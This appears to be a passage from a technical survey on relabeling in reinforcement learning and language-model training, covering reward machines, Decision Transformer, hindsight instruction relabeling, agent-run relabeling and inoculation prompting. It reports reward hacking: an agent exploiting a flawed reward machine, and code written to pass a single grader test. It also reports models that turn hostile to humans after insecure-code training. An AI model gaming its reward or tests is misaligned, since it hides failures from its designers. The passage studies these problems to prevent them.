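Any learner that maximizes the written reward will eventually take the shortcut, but relabeling makes it learn the shortcut sooner. This example assumes a learning rate of 1. Before the agent finds coffee, it has learned from empty-handed visits that the last step into the office is worth 1 to an agent with coffee. The first time it crosses the decoration with coffee, the step off the decoration gets a value of 0.9.

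From then on, the agent reinforces the shortcut even when it fails. When it steps on the decoration without coffee, the episode ends, and the value of that step for an agent without coffee is correctly 0. But CRM uses the same experience to update the value for an agent with coffee to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent learns to avoid the square when it has no coffee and to cross it when it does.

The agent's score does not reveal the error, because the same machine computes it and no one checks it against anything outside the machine. The shortcut earns 0.73, while an agent that did what the designer wanted would earn only 0.48. The agent that breaks decorations would score 1 on a scale where 1 is the score of the best policy for the written machine. Plain Q-learning would eventually have the same problem, so relabeling does not cause or hide the error. JIRP would detect the error if the environment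 gave the intended rewards, because the machine would predict 1 for the shortcut and the agent would receive 0.

The values in this example are calculated, not measured. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured how much faster agents learn with counterfactual updates, using reward machines they assumed were correct. The algorithm works the same way whether or not the machine matches what the designer wants, so the updates should also speed up learning with a flawed machine.

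Language models can also supply the event labels. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of their traffic light task and asked it which events had occurred. Without extra training, GPT-4o was almost as useful for tracking the task state as a detector trained on correct labels. This is evidence only about recognizing events, since a model that correctly detects every broken decoration can still leave the decorations out of a reward machine it writes.

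### Reading, testing and correcting the machine

The case for reward machines is that such mistakes are easier to find and fix than those in a neural network. A designer can read the machine for the coffee task in a minute and see that the delivery stage has no transition for decorations.

The designer can also test it without training an agent. The events coffee, office and decoration can form 39 sequences of one to three events. The flawed machine gives the wrong reward only for the sequence coffee, decoration, office. The number of sequences grows quickly for larger machines, and someone still has to decide the right reward for each one.

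Neither check would reveal a bad detector, since both start from the event names. To find one, the designer needs independent evidence, such as a person's count of broken decorations in a few test episodes. Prob-IRM's comparison with the known outcome of each episode serves a similar purpose, but only if that outcome reflects what the designer wanted.

Once the designer has corrected the machine, relabeling the old data speeds up the correction of the learned values, just as it sped up the mistake. The algorithm can compute new task states and rewards for every stored transition, as long as it also kept the events or enough information to detect them again. Each recorded step onto the decoration now has a target of 0 for an agent with coffee. With a learning rate of 0.5, two replays lower the value of that step from 0.81 to about 0.20 without the agent having to break any more decorations.

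This works well here partly because the flawed machine was too permissive, so its episodes continued past the point where they should have ended. An overly strict machine would have ended episodes too early, and relabeling cannot supply the missing steps. The old data may also lack actions that the corrected task requires, like the right turn that the warehouse robot never recorded.

Keeping the values learned under the old machine can save time, as it did in the gene therapy task, but the agent may still head for the decoration until new updates replace those values.

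## Rewritten instructions and returns in sequence models

Some agents use a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, instead of learning values. The model learns to imitate recorded trajectories, each labeled with either the return it earned or an instruction it turned out to satisfy. After training, a user gives the model a label for the result they want.

Training a sequence model on trajectories labeled with the returns they achieved or the instructions they fulfilled is a form of relabeling, because the label describes the actual outcome, whatever the agent was trying to do. If the method uses no value estimates, errors can't spread through bootstrapping. But the model can still learn to credit actions for an outcome that was due to luck, and if the label is an instruction, someone has to judge whether the trajectory satisfied it.

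### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer (2021), the best-known model of this kind, learns to predict each recorded action from the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. To use it, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent receives it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small ordinary network trained the same way does about as well on most standard datasets of simulated robots, so the return label seems to matter more than the transformer.

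Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a choice between a safe action and two gambles. Suppose the data contain 100 episodes of each, and each gamble pays off half the time:

| Action | Possible returns | Average | Episodes that returned 1 | Episodes that returned 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | 50 | 0 |
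| Large gamble | 5 or −15 | −5 | 0 | 50 |

If the user asks for a return of 1, the model copies the 150 episodes that returned 1. It takes the small gamble a third of the time, so it earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. If the user asks for 5, the model always takes the large gamble, which is the worst of the three actions. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

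The model has learned

p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) · p(R | s, a),

where R is the requested return. The last factor is the probability that an action produces exactly R, and it ignores what the action returns the rest of the time.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably achieve a target only if

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, target achieved) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

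Knowing that a trajectory achieved the target must give no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment, but it fails for the gambles and for the random jump that HER overvalues.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each trajectory with an average over similar trajectories:

1. Train a network to sort the trajectories into groups. The groups should help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state.
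2. Compute the average return of each group.
3. Train the sequence model with these averages as labels.

If the groups in the gambling example separate the three actions, the labels become 1, −2.5 and −5, and a request for 1 produces only the safe action. The averages are a kind of value estimate, but they don't use bootstrapping.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambles and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the data came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent earned 1 for creating a 128 tile. The best possible score was 1 in each task, and the results are averages over three runs:

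| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Elsewhere, the paper says that Decision Transformer could not exceed 0.2 in Connect Four, so its exact score there is unclear. In the game 2048, using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve Decision Transformer's performance. ESPER needs a good model of the environment and is sensitive to training settings.

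An opponent can cause the same problem, because a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that an earlier remedy, which labels trajectories with worst-case returns, computes those returns correctly only in deterministic environments.

Models can also miss the requested return even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that existing models on the HalfCheetah robot hardly responded to the requested return. Their method also trains a Q-function and penalizes the model when requesting a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This gives the user much better control but reintroduces bootstrapping.

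### When imitating success is safe

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that imitating the actions from successful trajectories never lowers the success rate, as long as the imitation is exact and "success" measures what the designer wants. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success probability across actions, divided by its squared mean. Imitation therefore tends to fail by changing very little. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent picks them equally often, imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

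This guarantee is consistent with the gambling example because asking for a return of 5 changes the definition of success. To keep the original objective, Russo rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of labeling a trajectory a success. If −15 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the safe action succeeds 80% of the time, the small gamble 62.5% and the large one 50%. Imitating the successes then raises the average return from −2.2 to −1.7.

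A stricter definition of success can work better, up to a point. The average rises to −1.4 if every return of at least 1 counts as a success, but falls to −5 if only a return of 5 counts. Russo finds the same pattern in an example with 100 actions, where very high thresholds favor volatile actions. Imitation can copy the actions of a lucky trajectory but, he writes, "cannot re-create the luck".

Luck is less of a problem when a language model writes an answer, because the state is the text so far and adding a given word always produces the same longer text. The main question is then whether the label is correct.

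### Instructions that fit the answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat an instruction as a goal. Their method, hindsight instruction relabeling, works as follows:

1. Give the model a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and sample an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the known solution. If it is wrong, change the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
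3. Train the model to produce its answer under the instruction that now fits. An extra loss term makes the answer less likely under instructions that don't fit.
4. Repeat with new samples. When testing the model, always ask for a correct answer.

Rewriting the instruction turns a wrong answer into an example of following an instruction. These examples may help because the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to follow both the original and rewritten instructions.

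Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with a small language model, FLAN-T5-large. It raised average accuracy from 27% to 68%, compared with 56% for imitating only the correct answers and 35% for PPO. The comparison with imitation is more informative because the two methods shared code and settings and differed mainly in whether they used wrong answers. More than half of the 12-point difference between them came from two tasks, in which the model had to track five or seven objects as people swapped them.

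A script with access to the correct answers judged the model's answers. If the script rejected a correct answer, perhaps because of an unexpected date format, plain imitation would only lose an example. Hindsight relabeling would train the model to give that answer when asked for a wrong one, and the extra loss term would make the model less likely to give it when asked for a correct one.

Arithmetic allows more specific relabeling. In the Countdown game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. If the target is 26 and the model writes 3 × 5 + 7, it has correctly solved the problem for a target of 22. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) replaces the target in such failures with the number the model reached. This raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 56% to 64%. A calculator can check the new label, so a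 judge is unlikely to get it wrong. Unlike the other methods here, this one learns values, which it reads from the language model's own outputs.

### Turning failed agent runs into successes

It is harder to say what a language model agent has achieved after a long series of searches, clicks and messages. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that prompts the model itself to identify other goals it could have achieved and write a short plan for each. ECHO stores these plans in a text memory for later attempts and doesn't change the model's weights.

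In one example, an agent in a grid world failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star along the way. ECHO wrote a plan for fetching the star. HER could not have used this goal, because the agent never reached the star. For the same reason, ECHO's plan is a prediction about what would work.

Hu and colleagues tested these predictions by giving 40 of the plans back to the agent, which reached the goal with 34 of them. Two attempts failed because the plan included impossible steps, and four because the agent didn't follow the plan. When ECHO has two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one, so a plan that is short because it omits a necessary step could keep ECHO from storing a better one. They say this was very rare, since the model can decline to propose a goal.

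ECHO earned 80% more reward than a basic agent in the grid world, and 42% more than the next best method. In a simulated workplace, where the agent had to question colleagues to find information, ECHO was 4.6% less accurate than the best method, which wrote general reflections on its past attempts. Both environments started from the same situation every time, which makes remembered plans more useful than they would be if the starting situation varied.

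Other methods use relabeled failures for training. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the price limit. The run fails its original task but is still a good example of how to compare suppliers. AgentHER discards runs with serious reasoning errors. For each remaining run, it lists what the agent achieved and has a language model write a new goal that fits, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. A second model from a different developer then checks whether the run satisfies the new goal.

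Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 22.3% after training on the successes alone and 29.9% when the relabeled failures were added. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 17.8% to 26.5%. Relabeling all 3,000 failures cost about three dollars.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to robots. When a robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, the method trains it on the easier tasks it accomplished in those attempts, so that progress carries over to the original task.

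### When the judge is wrong

Three human annotators checked a sample of AgentHER's new goals. On WebArena, they found 97.1% valid, compared with 94.1% when a single language model was the judge. The language-model judges also rejected valid goals, which made up 38.7% of their rejections.

Ding then removed parts of the procedure and measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Invalid new goals | Success rate |
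|---|---|---|
| Two different judges | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same judge used twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Two judges, no screening of failed runs | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| Two judges, no minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random new goals | not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful runs only | – | 17.8% |

Success fell as the labels got worse, although these changes also affected how many runs the model trained on. Even random goals led to more success than training only on successful runs, so part of the gain does not depend on accurate labels. But training on the failures under their original goals led to only 13.9% success.

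Ding estimates that the gain from relabeling is at least

p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε,

where p is the share of valid labels, Δ is the gain with perfect labels, and ε is the harm from invalid ones. With p at 0.971, relabeling helps unless ε is more than 33 times as large as Δ. This makes occasional mistakes look harmless, but a judge may make the same mistake repeatedly. If both judges accepted a full shopping cart as a purchase, every such run would teach the agent to stop before paying.

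Even a perfect judge would not account for luck. If a button on an unreliable website works one time in five, the judge will correctly credit only the runs in which it worked, so the button will work in every credited example used to train the model.

Running the agent again can reveal such cases. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), which turns relabeled failures into a knowledge base, does this and notes that the second run may differ from the first. It reports that relabeling improved success rates on all its benchmarks.

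### The same responses under another instruction

Changing an instruction can also limit what a model learns from flawed data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training data, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the instruction after training.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

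The method also works for more serious problems. Language models trained to write insecure code often start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced this wider misbehavior, but the models still wrote insecure code, even when prompted without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. Two results support this. A similar instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code had no such effect, and an instruction that relied on a made-up fact worked only after the model had learned that fact.

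The same approach could reduce the harm from a flawed reward. If a grader runs only one test, a model can earn full marks with code that passes that test but fails on every other input. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), uses training instructions that explicitly ask for such code. The cheating response then follows its instruction, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to cheat when the user wants a general solution. Hindsight instruction relabeling similarly pairs a wrong answer with an instruction to give a wrong answer, but it requires judging each answer. An inoculation instruction can cover a whole dataset if the designer knows which behavior to describe.

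The instruction also has to elicit the unwanted behavior from the model before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instructions that elicit it more strongly also suppress it better after training. But many of the instructions it tested failed to elicit harmful behavior, possibly because the models refused.

As a side effect, the instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, although this did not happen with a smaller model. More seriously, the unwanted behavior can return. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back the wider misbehavior, even though this instruction was not in the training data.

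*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied which prompts bring back a behavior after inoculation prompting, using two behaviors and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The behavior returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the return better than the prompt's wording or meaning did, so a designer who only reads prompts may not recognize the ones that bring the behavior back.
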